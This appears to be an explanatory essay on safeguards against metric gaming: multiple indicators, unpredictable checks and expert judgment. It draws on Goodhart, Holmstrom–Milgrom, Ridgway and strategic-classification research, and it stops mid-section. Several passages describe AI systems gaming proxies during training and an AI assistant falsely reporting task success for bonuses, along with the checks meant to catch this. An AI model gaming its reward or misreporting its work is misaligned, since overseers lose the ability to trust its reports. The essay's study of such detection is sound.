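# Many indicators, unpredictable checks and expert judgment as safeguards against metric gaming

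## What goes wrong when one metric is optimized, and what is proposed against it

Organizations that cannot observe everything they care about use proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for goals such as learning, public safety or helpful answers. A school authority judges schools by test results, a police force judges its units by the share of crimes they solve, and an AI company trains a chatbot to raise the score its answers get from a second model built to predict human approval. Proxies save time, let outsiders compare results, and work well for many purposes. Trouble tends to start when money or promotion depends on a proxy, because people then look for ways to raise the number without advancing the goal, which is called gaming. Gaming includes cheating, but also legal conduct, such as cutting science lessons to make room for arithmetic practice when only arithmetic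 counts.

Researchers and managers have proposed three broad safeguards against metric gaming: using many indicators at once, making checks hard to predict, and relying on professional judgment. Others would instead keep a few hard numbers and accept some gaming. Which approach is right depends a good deal on what goes wrong when someone optimizes a single number.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

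In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy to control inflation. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to pick the measure that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. That year Charles Goodhart, a British economist, told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted without naming its origin, he calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation.

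*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) points out that the law concerns relationships that are statistically real but depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. When the rules change, the people behind the data change what they do. Goodhart adds that the authority that set the target also wants to report success, and may ignore manipulation it notices. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997.

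Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, came to a similar law from evaluating public programs, and Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, thinks he was probably first. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to distort the activity it was meant to track (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*).

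Campbell's law therefore contains two claims, and police clearance rates (the proportion of crimes solved) illustrate both. Officers under pressure to raise the rate can delay recording a complaint until they have solved it, which makes the statistic misleading. They can also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he may not have committed, which corrupts the justice process itself. Campbell took this case from a sociologist's fieldwork and described his evidence as mostly anecdotal. Like many others at the time, he assumed that using several imperfect indicators together would ease the problem.

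### Four mechanisms

Both laws describe a result but not its cause. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and they distinguish four causes. In their basic setup, a regulator (whoever sets the metric) cannot see the goal G, so it accepts only options whose metric M clears a threshold.

In regressional Goodhart, the metric M equals the goal G plus random noise, so selecting the highest values of M also selects for high noise. If goal and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, a school that scores 20 points above average on one exam is expected to be only 10 points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric. It is fairly mild in their simple model, since the options that clear the threshold are still better on average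 than the rest, though by less than their scores indicate.

The extremal kind can do more harm, because selection pushes into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit will understate the damage to expect from the worst storms. The same error occurs when an analyst fits a straight line to data from a narrow range and then extends the line far outside that range.

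In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the metric and the goal. For example, a planner might choose a site for its measured wind speeds, then build so many windmills there that they slow the wind. This can happen even if the planner misunderstood nothing beforehand. Manheim and Garrabrant observe that a moderate intervention can do better than an extreme one in such cases.

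Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. In the standard example, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legendary, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to kill. The bounty created that behavior, but in other cases the second party already has a different goal and arranges for the regulator's selection to serve it.

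Only the adversarial mechanism requires someone to game the metric. The other three can occur even when the evaluator is conscientious and the subjects are honest or are not people, so a safeguard that only discourages cheating does not prevent them. Manheim and Garrabrant consider a single metric for simplicity, but they note in a footnote that similar dynamics apply when several metrics are used.

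### Why effort leaves the unmeasured task

People often game a metric by doing more of the work it counts and less of the work it doesn't. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) developed the standard economic model of this behavior in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Their leading example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to sacrifice curiosity, creative thinking and written expression to the narrow skills that standardized tests cover.

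The model has a principal, here the school authority, and an agent, the teacher, who decides how much effort to put into each of several tasks. The authority sees only imperfect signals of that effort. It pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of measured performance. The teacher raises effort on each task until the reward for a little more equals its personal cost:

αᵢ = ∂C/∂tᵢ

In this formula, tᵢ is the teacher's effort on task i, αᵢ is the pay rate for that task, and C is the teacher's total cost of effort, so the right-hand side is the added cost of slightly more work on task i. If an extra hour is equally tiring whichever task it goes to, this added cost is the same for every task, and the teacher will put effort into every task only if the pay rates are also equal. The authority cannot measure curiosity, so the pay rate for it is zero, and any positive rate for test scores, however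 small, draws all the effort to the tests.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when one task can be measured well and the worker responds strongly to pay. Their proof assumes that the unmeasured task is essential, meaning the whole job is worthless without it. It also assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the employer asks.

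Most teachers presumably care how they spend their time, so the shift toward tested work is gradual. Suppose a teacher divides ten hours a week between tested and untested work, and the satisfaction from one more hour of either is 10 minus the hours already spent on it. With no bonus, the teacher spends five hours on each. A bonus worth 2 per tested hour changes the split to six tested and four untested, because 10 − 6 + 2 equals 10 − 4. Suppose also that the value to pupils is the square root of the tested hours plus the square root of the untested hours, so the first hours on each kind of work do the most good.

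| Bonus per tested hour | Tested hours | Untested hours | Value to pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

If test scores rise in step with tested hours, they double from the top row to the bottom, while the value to pupils falls by 29 percent. The first hour the teacher moves reduces that value by about half a percent, and the last two reduce what was left by a quarter. In this example, only a strong incentive does much harm.

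The table fixes the week at ten hours, and supporters of test-based pay would object to that. If the bonus of 2 also drew out an eleventh hour, the teacher would split the time 6.5 to 4.5 and the value would be 4.67, more than any ten-hour week can produce. Whether incentive pay helps therefore depends on how much new effort it brings compared with how much it diverts, which is an empirical question. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula also gives a larger bonus on the tested part where work on basic skills makes higher skills easier to teach.

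Besides weak incentive pay, they also propose redrawing jobs so that one worker does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest under weak ones. The real-world patterns they cite fit the model. For example, fast-food franchisees keep at least 90 percent of sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned stores typically get no explicit incentive pay. In the model, this difference comes from who owns the store's long-term value, which is hard to measure. But companies choose these arrangements for many reasons, so the fit is only suggestive.

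### Ridgway's warning about adding more measures

If one measure diverts effort, the natural response is to add others. V. F. Ridgway found fault with that response in "Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements", a 1956 article in *Administrative Science Quarterly*. According to a summary of the same title by the accounting professor Martin, Ridgway examined single, multiple and composite measures in turn.

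His examples of single measures are much like Campbell's. When bosses counted the interviews that public employment interviewers held, the interviewers rushed through them and placed few applicants in jobs. Investigators with a quota of eight cases a month picked easy ones near the end of the month and left urgent, difficult ones waiting.

Ridgway argued that several separate measures, such as the eight areas of business performance that the management writer Peter Drucker listed in 1954, leave people to guess whether a gain on one is worth a loss on another. People can also relieve pressure on one measure by slackening on another. A composite settles the trade-off in advance by combining the measures into one score with fixed weights. But an Air Force composite brought tension, lower morale, antagonism between crews and distorted communication. Ridgway reported no such trouble with a composite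 that the American Institute of Management used to rank corporate managements, though in that case an outside body did the scoring.

A handful of cases cannot show how often any of this happens, and Ridgway ended by asking for more research. According to a short website note on his article, also titled *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, he also said that people are likely to treat even measures kept "for information only" as a definition of what matters in the job, and to act accordingly. Multi-measure systems spread despite Ridgway's doubts, including the balanced scorecard, which uses customer and internal measures alongside financial ones.

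### Three families of safeguard

Manheim gives the fullest list of design strategies against gaming, with a drawback for nearly every one. Two of the strategies use more indicators. Diversification adds measures for neglected parts of the goal. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science, art and physical education count for nothing, and even a crude measure of them relieves some of the pressure to cut them. Aggregation combines measures that call for different behavior, which makes it harder to raise all of them by a trick. Manheim warns that extra measures do not help if the same exploit works on all of them. For example, testing five more subjects does not stop pupils from cheating on tests, and it takes up more class time.

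Three other strategies keep people from knowing the exact target in advance. Evaluators can keep a measure's content or weight secret from the people it will judge, choose the metric after those people have acted (post hoc specification), or leave the weights or rewards partly to chance (randomization), an approach supported by theory on random checks. All three can look unfair. Secret metrics also leak as people see who gets rewarded, so Manheim considers them most useful when the evaluator uses a metric once and then changes it, as with new exam questions each year. Secrecy works only where people understand the goal, since a student who does not know the subject of a test has no reason to study for it. As a compromise for post hoc specification, he suggests announcing the full set of measures beforehand and deciding later only which to discard or how to weight them.

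The third family relies on human judgment, which Manheim calls "soft metrics". Programmers who rate one another's work will not reward fast but sloppy code the way a line count would. But they may reward flattery, and they may undermine each other if the rewards are zero-sum.

Limiting maximization, where the score only has to clear a standard, is harder to classify. It is closest to judgment, because once the score is good enough, something else must guide the remaining effort, usually the worker's own sense of the job. It can also be combined with the other strategies. The teacher example shows its appeal, since almost all the harm there came from strong incentives. But a limit can itself become a target, as when airlines tried to schedule flight crews as close as possible to the legal cap on duty hours. Manheim's list ends with abandoning measurement altogether, for cases where the incentive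 does more harm than good.

Each family of safeguards should be judged on whether it resists gaming by people and whether it resists a stronger optimizer. Manheim and Garrabrant tie the seriousness of Goodhart effects to the amount of power directed at the proxy, and therefore consider them especially critical for AI. This power is called optimization pressure, meaning how hard and how widely the evaluated party searches for ways to raise its score. A teacher or a hospital manager tries a few approaches, runs short of time and has colleagues who might notice. A training procedure for an AI model can try an enormous number of variations and keep whatever scores best, without any intent to cheat, so it can run into the extremal mechanism in places no person would have looked. Adding a writing test to an arithmetic test may be enough protection against a teacher who knows no trick that works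 on both, but it fails against a search through millions of candidate answers if both tests reward the same oddity.

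## The case for many indicators

Advocates of many indicators accept that every measure of a goal has flaws. They claim that several measures with different flaws track the goal more closely than any one of them and leave less room for gaming. An indicator portfolio is a set of measures of the same goal, shown side by side or combined. The best-known portfolio in business is the balanced scorecard, which Robert Kaplan, an accounting professor, and David Norton, a management consultant, introduced in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1992.

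### The balanced scorecard

Kaplan and Norton had studied companies that owed much of their value to intangible assets, such as skilled staff and loyal customers. Kaplan recalls in *Conceptual Foundations of the Balanced Scorecard* that they believed companies would manage these assets better only if they built measures of them into their management systems. Financial accounts show changes in these assets late. A company can raise this year's profit by cutting staff training, and its accounts will look better until the untrained staff start to lose customers.

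The scorecard puts financial results beside three other perspectives, each with its own question. Managers start from the firm's strategy, write down a few goals under each perspective, and pick a measure for each goal. A parcel company that wants to win business customers through reliable delivery might fill it in like this:

| Perspective | Question | Goal | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | How do we look to shareholders? | Profitable growth | Return on capital |
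| Customer | How do customers see us? | Reliability | Share of parcels on time; share of contracts renewed |
| Internal business | What must we do well? | Accurate sorting | Misrouted parcels per thousand |
| Innovation and learning | Can we keep improving? | Skilled staff | Share of sorters trained on new equipment |

The four perspectives are supposed to form a causal chain, an idea that Kaplan and Norton developed further in later work. For example, trained sorters misroute fewer parcels, so more parcels arrive on time, customers renew their contracts, and the return on capital rises. If the chain holds, a drop in training is an early warning of a drop in profit, and managers can see when someone has improved this year's result by harming next year's.

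Each link is a hypothesis, though, and a chain can fail even when every link is plausible. In Manheim's basketball example, taller people and better-coordinated people both play better, yet very tall people tend to be less coordinated than moderately tall ones. On a scorecard, if training has a correlation of 0.5 with punctual delivery, and punctual delivery has a correlation of 0.5 with contract renewals, the correlation between training and renewals can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. A firm that never checks the links against its own records may be paying for training that does not raise profit.

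### Dashboards and composites

The parcel company's table is a dashboard: it shows the measures separately, and managers weigh them. A firm that wants to tie bonuses to its scorecard has to either combine the measures into a composite with fixed weights or have someone decide the bonus by judgment.

Composites make comparison and ranking easier. They can help a committee whose members have different goals reach agreement, since each member can have a measure included. They also reduce noise. In the earlier example, a school that scored 20 points above average on one noisy exam was probably only 10 points better than average. If the 20 points were an average over four exams with independent noise, the expected advantage would be 16.

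A single number doesn't show which results produced it. A clinic that scores 0.9 for speed and 0.3 for accuracy has the same average as one that scores 0.6 for both. Multiplying the scores instead gives 0.27 for the first clinic and 0.36 for the second, so a product penalizes neglecting either measure. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026), which proposes a system for managing long-running AI assistants, uses such a product as its default performance review, combining success, speed, cost and audit results.

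Combining groups into one score can also hide differences in who is being measured. Suppose that 80 percent of pupils in the North district come from poor families, and that these pupils average 60 on a test while the others average 80. In the South district only 20 percent are poor, and poor pupils average 55 while the others average 75. North's pupils score five points higher in both groups, yet its overall average is 64 and South's is 71. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Manheim cites real education rankings in which places that look worse overall serve every group of pupils better, and recommends keeping some measures separate for this reason.

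Besides leaving trade-offs unsettled, which bothered Ridgway, dashboards can let managers choose which number to apply. Manheim warns that the metrics may then mask decisions made on other grounds. Composites commit the evaluator in advance, but a complicated one makes it harder for both the designer and the people being scored to see how someone could game it.

### Measuring the neglected work

Using several indicators can bring effort back to work that a single measure leaves out. In the earlier example, a bonus of 6 per tested hour led a teacher with ten hours to spend eight on tested work and two on untested work. Suppose the school adds a bonus of 4 per untested hour, based on a crude record such as time spent in arts classes. The teacher then settles at six and four, because 10 − 6 + 6 equals 10 − 4 + 4, and the value to pupils rises from 4.24 to 4.45, close to the 4.47 of a week with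 no bonus. Only the gap between the two bonuses affects the split in this example, so the school can keep a strong incentive for tested work if it rewards untested work nearly as well.

The calculation assumes that the crude record rises only when the teacher does real work. If showing films also counts as an arts class, the timetable will look balanced but pupils will gain much less.

Universities often judge scientists by the h-index, which is the largest number h such that a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. Manheim observes that datasets and software are cited less than their importance deserves. A researcher who wants tenure does better to keep a dataset private and write more papers from it than to publish it. A set of indicators that also counted shared datasets would give that researcher some reason to release the data.

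This approach has a limit, because the evaluator can always find another neglected task. Counting classroom hours discourages teachers from planning lessons and consulting colleagues. The school could also require fixed amounts of planning and consultation, but teachers would then lose the freedom to do whatever helps their own pupils most. Manheim also points out that each added measure has to be checked for ways to game it.

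### Measures that pull against each other

Using two measures together can make gaming harder when the easiest trick for improving one worsens the other. If a call center counts only the calls each worker handles, workers have a reason to hang up early. If it also counts how many customers call back about the same problem, hanging up early worsens the second figure, while solving problems faster improves both. Manheim gives a similar example from sales, where pushy tactics raise this month's figures but later show up as fewer repeat purchases or unhappier customers.

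How well a composite score deters gaming depends on its weights. If hanging up early adds 10 points to a worker's score for calls handled and takes 6 points off the score for repeat calls, it still adds 2 points to a composite with equal weights. It lowers the composite only when repeat calls carry more than 62.5 percent of the weight. On a dashboard, a supervisor who looks at both scores would notice one rising as the other falls.

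A pair of measures that blocks one trick may not block another, such as logging the second call under a new customer number, so the designer has to know roughly which tricks are available. Manheim suggests imagining how people might game a proposed metric, which he calls pre-gaming. He still recommends regular reviews, because people's behavior changes after the metric is in place.

### Independent checks

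The mathematical version of the argument concerns false claims. Suppose an AI assistant reports whether it has completed a task and earns a bonus for each reported success. Its owner can test a report in several ways, for example by asking the assistant for an account of its work, reading the log of the tools it used, or running a program that examines the result. If there are K checks and check k catches a false claim with probability sₖ, the chance that a false claim gets past all of them is

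(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) ⋯ (1 − s_K)

When every check has the same strength s, this becomes (1 − s)^K. With s = 0.5, one check lets through half of all false claims, two let through a quarter, and five let through about 3 percent. A single check would have to catch about 97 percent to do as well. Su presents this result as a limit on gaming and argues that near-perfect checks are rare for open-ended work, so several independent checks are a cheaper substitute. The formula can also guide budgeting. Two checks that each catch half of false claims let through 25 percent, while one check that catches 70 percent lets through 30 percent, so the pair is better if it costs no more.

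Su states several conditions for the result. The checks must catch false claims independently of one another, which is hard to arrange when they all rely on the same people or data. One objection must be enough to reject a claim, so the formula does not describe a composite, in which four good scores can outweigh one bad one. The assistant must lose at least as much from a rejected false claim as it hoped to gain, and must gain as much from an accepted one as from a real success. Su also treats the strength of each check as fixed. If the assistant can influence which check it faces, the checks are no longer independent.

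The 3 percent figure is the chance that any given false claim survives, not the share of accepted claims that are false. If an assistant makes 100 claims and 90 are false, about three false claims will survive alongside the ten true ones, so more than a fifth of the accepted claims will be false. The penalties matter because they discourage an assistant from making so many false claims.

The formula leaves out false alarms, which become more common as checks are added. If five checks each wrongly reject 5 percent of honest claims, independently of one another, together they reject about 23 percent of them. An evaluator who adds checks without improving them may punish a good deal of honest work.

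Su's multi-channel test of the result is a simulation in which formulas determine how often an artificial assistant makes false claims and how often an audit catches them. The assistant worked through 3,000 tasks in each of 20 runs. With the full system, 11.5 percent of its claimed successes were false. Replacing the review's several measures with a single one raised this only to 11.7 percent, and Su accepts that the multi-measure review made no real contribution at these settings. None of the reported runs varied the number of checks, so the simulation does not confirm that gaming falls as the formula predicts. Su also ran 240 trials with two real language models, but the tasks were short and had outside verification, and the models made almost no false claims for extra checks to catch. Support for the 3 percent figure therefore comes from the arithmetic and its assumptions.

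### Evidence from experiments

Experiments suggest that using several measures can also help managers keep the real goal in mind. Managers sometimes start to treat a measure as if it were the strategy it represents, which accounting researchers call surrogation. For instance, the manager of a hotel chain that aims to please its guests might come to see the job as raising the guest survey score. This differs from deliberate gaming, since the manager may believe that a higher score means happier guests.

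Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, ran two experiments on how pay affects this confusion. They drew on attribute substitution, the psychological theory that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. They predicted, and found, that managers surrogate most when their pay depends on a single measure of a strategic goal, and less when it depends on several. Because the researchers set the pay schemes, they could attribute the difference to pay. But an experiment cannot reproduce the years a real manager has to learn a bonus formula and look for ways around it.

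Later experiments suggest that surrogation depends on more than the number of measures. According to *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, managers who take part in choosing the strategy are less prone to surrogation. A firm might therefore reduce it without adding measures, by involving the people it evaluates in that choice. A brain-imaging experiment, *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, found that phrases describing measures produced brain activity more like that for concrete words than phrases describing strategy did. This fits the idea that measures are easier to think about, but it is only indirect evidence about how managers make decisions at work.

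*Surrogation*, another experimental study, found that the presence of a measure is enough to cause the confusion, even when no pay depends on it. This supports Ridgway's warning about measures kept only for information. It also makes it less likely that a firm could avoid surrogation by removing the bonus while still reporting a single number. If managers will see a number anyway, the 2012 experiments are a reason to show them more than one, at least where the firm also bases pay on those numbers.

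## The case for checks that cannot be predicted

Supporters of unpredictable checks want to keep measuring, but they think people can game a measure mainly because they know in advance what the evaluator will look at, when, and how much it will count. U.S. News, for example, ranked American law schools by a formula with published weights: 40 percent for perceived quality, 25 for selectivity, 20 for graduates' job placement and 15 for faculty resources. Some schools cut full-time enrollment to raise the median entrance score, and some created make-work jobs for their own graduates.

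Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, use the rankings to motivate a study of opacity, or deliberate vagueness about what an evaluator will reward. They trace the idea to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would have to study every part of a subject if they could not know which part the examiners would pick. In 2004 Bevan and Hood made a similar case in the *British Medical Journal* for assessing English hospitals unpredictably, since the hospitals had been gaming a published list of indicators. They compared this approach to an unseen exam, where the safest plan is to cover the whole syllabus.

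### Four devices

An evaluator can make a check unpredictable in four ways. It can randomize the timing, so that a hospital knows what the inspector will examine but not on which day. It can keep the content of the check secret. It can rotate the content, perhaps examining infections this year and medication errors next year. Finally, it can publish all the measures but choose their weights only after the results are in.

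Each device stops only some tricks. A surprise visit catches a ward that is clean only on inspection days, but it does not improve work the inspector never examines. Secret or rotating content encourages people to cover everything that might come up, and some AI developers resample their scoring criteria during training for the same reason. Unknown weights discourage a school from putting all its effort into one measure. They do little to stop a trick that takes little effort, though, because a law school that invents jobs for its graduates still gains as long as placement may count.

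### When cheating stops paying

The argument for random inspection rests on a simple condition. Suppose cheating brings a gain g, an inspector catches the cheat with probability p, and the penalty is F. The cheat expects to end up with g − pF, so cheating does not pay when

pF > g, or equivalently F > g/p

Suppose a restaurant saves $40 each night it skips cleaning the kitchen. If an inspector comes on one day in 100, chosen at random, and always notices a dirty kitchen, the fine has to exceed $4,000 to deter the owner, because an owner who never cleans saves $40 a night for an average of 100 nights between visits. If the inspector comes on one day in 200, the fine has to exceed $8,000. The required fine doubles again if inspectors miss half of the dirty kitchens they visit.

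Low inspection rates therefore need high penalties, but penalties have limits. A small restaurant may go bankrupt before it pays $8,000, and an inspector's mistake would cost an honest owner the same amount. Penalties that only take back the gain are too weak at any inspection rate below 100 percent. For example, a student who loses only the marks for a copied essay when caught still gains on average by copying.

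Announced visits fail to meet the condition. If the inspector always comes on the first of the month, the owner cleans the night before. On all other nights p is zero, so no fine is large enough. Promising at most one visit a quarter creates a similar problem, because the owner is safe for the rest of the quarter once the inspector has left. Random timing works best when a visit is possible every day, including the day after an inspection.

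The condition also implies that a weak check may deter nobody. Suppose drivers gain $5 from speeding and the fine is $100, so they slow down only if the chance of a fine is above 5 percent. If police can only patrol enough to make the chance 3 percent every day, they deter no one. If they instead concentrate their patrols on half of the days, the chance on those days is 6 percent, and drivers who can tell that a crackdown is on will slow down. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that such crackdowns can be part of the best strategy for police who want to minimize crime. The condition assumes that offenders weigh the odds, and field evidence is needed to show how far real offenders do.

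### When to announce the test

Edward Lazear's *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) applied the same reasoning to the dispute over high-stakes testing, whose defenders argue that learning the tested material is better than learning nothing. The paper used the deterrence of speeding as a metaphor and concluded that the right policy depends on how difficult learning and monitoring are. When pupils find learning hard, the school should announce exactly what the test will require. Pupils who learn more easily do better with a vaguer standard.

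Suppose a syllabus has 20 topics and the exam tests four of them. Each tested topic is worth 10 to a pupil who knows it. If the school announces the four topics, learning one of them is worth 10 and learning any other is worth nothing. If it keeps them secret, each topic has a one-in-five chance of appearing, so learning any topic is worth 2 on average.

| Pupil's cost of learning a topic | Topics learned if announced | Topics learned if secret |
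|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping the test topics secret makes a pupil who finds learning easy learn the whole syllabus, but it makes a pupil who finds learning hard give up. In a class with only these two kinds of pupil, secrecy produces more total learning when more than a fifth of the pupils find learning easy, although the rest learn nothing. A school that cares about its weakest pupils might still announce the topics.

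Keeping the tested topics secret motivates more pupils when the stakes are higher or more topics are tested. If each tested topic were worth 30 instead of 10, each topic would be worth 6 on average under a secret test, and the second pupil would also learn all 20. Announcing the topics therefore suits evaluators who can check little and cannot attach large consequences to the results. It is a poor choice when the untested topics matter most, because pupils will predictably skip them.

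### Keeping the weights unknown

In Lazear's analysis, the exam can cover only some topics. Ederer and colleagues ask whether opacity can still help when the evaluator can measure and reward every task. They extend Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which a worker divides effort between tasks, by assuming the worker knows something the employer does not.

Suppose a regulator wants hospital managers to cut both waiting times and infections. Some managers find waiting times easier to improve and others find infections easier, but only the manager knows which. Effort on the harder task is λ times as burdensome as effort on the easier one. If the regulator pays equally for both results, each manager works only on the easier task. Paying λ times as much for the harder one would balance the effort, but the regulator doesn't know which task that is. If managers could choose between two contracts,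 they would pick the one that pays extra for the task they already find easy. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published linear contracts can get both kinds of manager to work on both tasks.

Their alternative is a coin toss. With equal probability, the regulator pays a rate β for waiting times and a smaller rate kβ for infections, or the reverse, and managers learn the outcome only after they have done the work. A manager who has neglected infections will be paid badly if the toss favors infections. A risk-averse manager insures against this by working on both. As long as both efforts are positive, the gap between them is

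gap = ln[(λ − k)/(1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)]

where r measures the manager's aversion to risk. The gap shrinks when managers are more cautious, when the stakes are higher, when the two tasks are closer in difficulty, and when the two possible pay schemes differ more.

The table uses λ = 1.25, β = 9 and k = 0, so the regulator rewards only the measure chosen by the toss. The last column shows the extra average pay a manager would need to accept the gamble. A published contract that paid a guaranteed 4.5 for each measure would lead the manager to put 4.5 units of effort into the easier task and none into the harder one.

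| Risk aversion r | Effort on easier task | Effort on harder task | Extra pay for the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 4.09 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 3.16 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.02 | 2.47 | 1.23 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 1.92 | 1.67 | 0.06 |

The least cautious manager accepts the gamble and ignores the harder task, so the regulator pays for the risk without getting balanced effort. The most cautious manager nearly balances the two tasks and needs the least extra pay, because similar results on both measures earn similar pay whichever way the toss falls.

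Opacity beats the best published contract only if the manager privately knows which task is easier and is risk-averse enough to work on both, and the regulator values balance enough to outweigh the difference in difficulty. If any of these conditions fails, some published contract does better. When all three hold, the coin toss is most attractive if the two tasks are close in difficulty, if managers are very cautious, or if the measures are accurate. Accuracy matters because pay that depends mostly on one measure exposes the manager to luck in that measure, which equal weights would partly average out. If the errors in the two measures move together, averaging helps little, so the coin toss loses less by not averaging.

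The result depends heavily on a restriction to contracts that pay a fixed rate per unit of measured performance. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that, if contracts could be arbitrarily complicated, a published contract could give managers the same incentives as the coin toss for less money. They defend the restriction by arguing that people respond erratically to complicated pay schemes, and cite an experiment in which people did. This defense is reasonable for hospital managers but weaker for large firms that can hire people to study a contract.

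The regulator does not have to commit to a fair coin toss in advance. In an earlier version of the paper, the employer chose the weights after seeing the results, and the worker's efforts were even more balanced. The employer then prefers the scheme that pays the worker less, so the more the worker concentrates on one task, the less likely that task is to earn the higher rate.

### What secrecy costs

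Advocates of unpredictable checks admit several drawbacks, and unfairness is the most visible. In the table's third row, the toss would decide whether the manager receives a variable payment of about 22 or about 11 for the same work. Economists can include the average cost of that risk in the contract, but a manager who draws 11 may still feel cheated. Manheim notes that public authorities must meet a higher standard of fairness than private firms, and that the law sometimes requires transparency.

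Secrecy also weakens learning. A nurse who finds out in December that hand-washing counted in March can't use that information to improve in April, and a student who never sees the marking scheme can't tell which mistakes mattered. Rotating tests makes progress harder to judge, because a rise in scores may only mean that this year's test was easier than last year's.

An evaluator who chooses the weights after the work is done can pick ones that justify a decision already made or favor a friend. Manheim suggests having an uninvolved third party choose the weights, or setting them by a random procedure fixed beforehand. He also warns that managers whose own superiors judge them on the results have a reason to tell their staff what the secret measure is. A random draw made after the work is done is safer against such leaks, because until then there is nothing to reveal.

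Even without a leak, each payment reveals something about the rule. If a bonus is a fixed weighted sum of two scores, two managers who compare their scores and bonuses can usually work out both weights. Campaigners organized a similar effort to reverse-engineer the secret credit-scoring algorithm of Schufa, a German company, by asking members of the public to donate their data.

### When a hidden rule hurts the evaluator

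Computer scientists study a related problem called strategic classification, in which people change their data to get a favorable decision from a rule, such as one for approving loans. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the price of opacity as the evaluator's error rate with a hidden rule minus its error rate with a published one. When the price is positive, the evaluator makes more errors by hiding the rule.

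A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose applicants who score at least 50 will repay a loan, and anyone can inflate their score by up to 10 points. A lender that knows this sets the bar at 60. If it publishes the bar, applicants between 50 and 60 inflate their scores to 60, those below 50 cannot reach it, and the lender makes no mistakes. If it hides the bar and applicants guess 58, those between 50 and 58 inflate their scores to 58 and those between 58 and 60 do nothing. The lender then refuses every good borrower between 50 and 60 because the guess was two points too low. If applicants guess 62 instead, the lender loses only those between 50 and 52, who wrongly think they cannot reach the bar.

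Ghalme and colleagues tested this on 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, an American lending platform, with simulated applicants who learned the rule from past decisions. Keeping the rule secret lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few decisions, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. With few decisions to learn from, roughly half of the creditworthy applicants who would have passed under a published rule were refused. Applicants with few connections on the platform fared worse because they had fewer examples to learn from. The simulation used the platform's own risk scores in place of actual repayment, so accuracy here means agreement with those scores.

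Hiding the rule can also help a lender, since a bad guess sometimes keeps out an applicant who would have gamed the rule. It tends to hurt a lender that sets its bar as if everyone knew it. A lender that could predict applicants' guesses could allow for them, but hiding the rule makes those guesses harder to predict. Rotating the rules does not remove the difficulty. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification? (2025)* considers people who respond to an average of past rules, and finds that hiding the current rule weakens the guaranteed limit on how many mistakes the evaluator will make.

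A middle course is to publish the possible rules and hide only which one will be used. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) gives the example of a firm that announces its coding interview will test either problem-solving or algorithms, but not which. Candidates who want to be sure of passing must prepare for both, and those who are good at only one may find that too much work. In the paper's model, the best policy generally lies between full disclosure and full secrecy, and the right set of possible rules can make decisions more accurate than they would be if nobody adjusted their data. Hiding only the pass mark has a limited effect.

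This result assumes that people prepare for the worst case, whereas a candidate willing to gamble would study one subject and hope to be tested on it. For any given rule, adding possibilities to the published set can raise but never lower the effort a qualified candidate needs to be certain of passing. Hikri and Rosenfeld therefore include a regulator that limits how much ambiguity an evaluator may create. Partial disclosure may also be fairer than full disclosure or none. In *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning (2025)*, which models people who update their beliefs about the rule, the gap in outcomes between groups that can easily change their data and groups that cannot is often smallest at an intermediate level of transparency.

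## The case for expert judgment and peer review

Adding indicators or hiding the test changes what people know about the formula that scores them, but a formula still decides the result. Advocates of expert judgment would have a trained person decide instead. For example, until 1992 the American retailer Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profit on the repairs that customers authorized, and the mechanics misled customers into paying for unnecessary ones. A good supervisor can often tell whether a repair was necessary, even though no contract could define "necessary" well enough for a court to enforce it.

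Subjective evaluation is assessment by a person's judgment, without a formula that determines the result. It is common even where numbers are plentiful. Investment banks can count the fees a banker brings in, yet they spend heavily on judging the quality of the deals and how well the banker trains junior staff.

### When a promised bonus is credible

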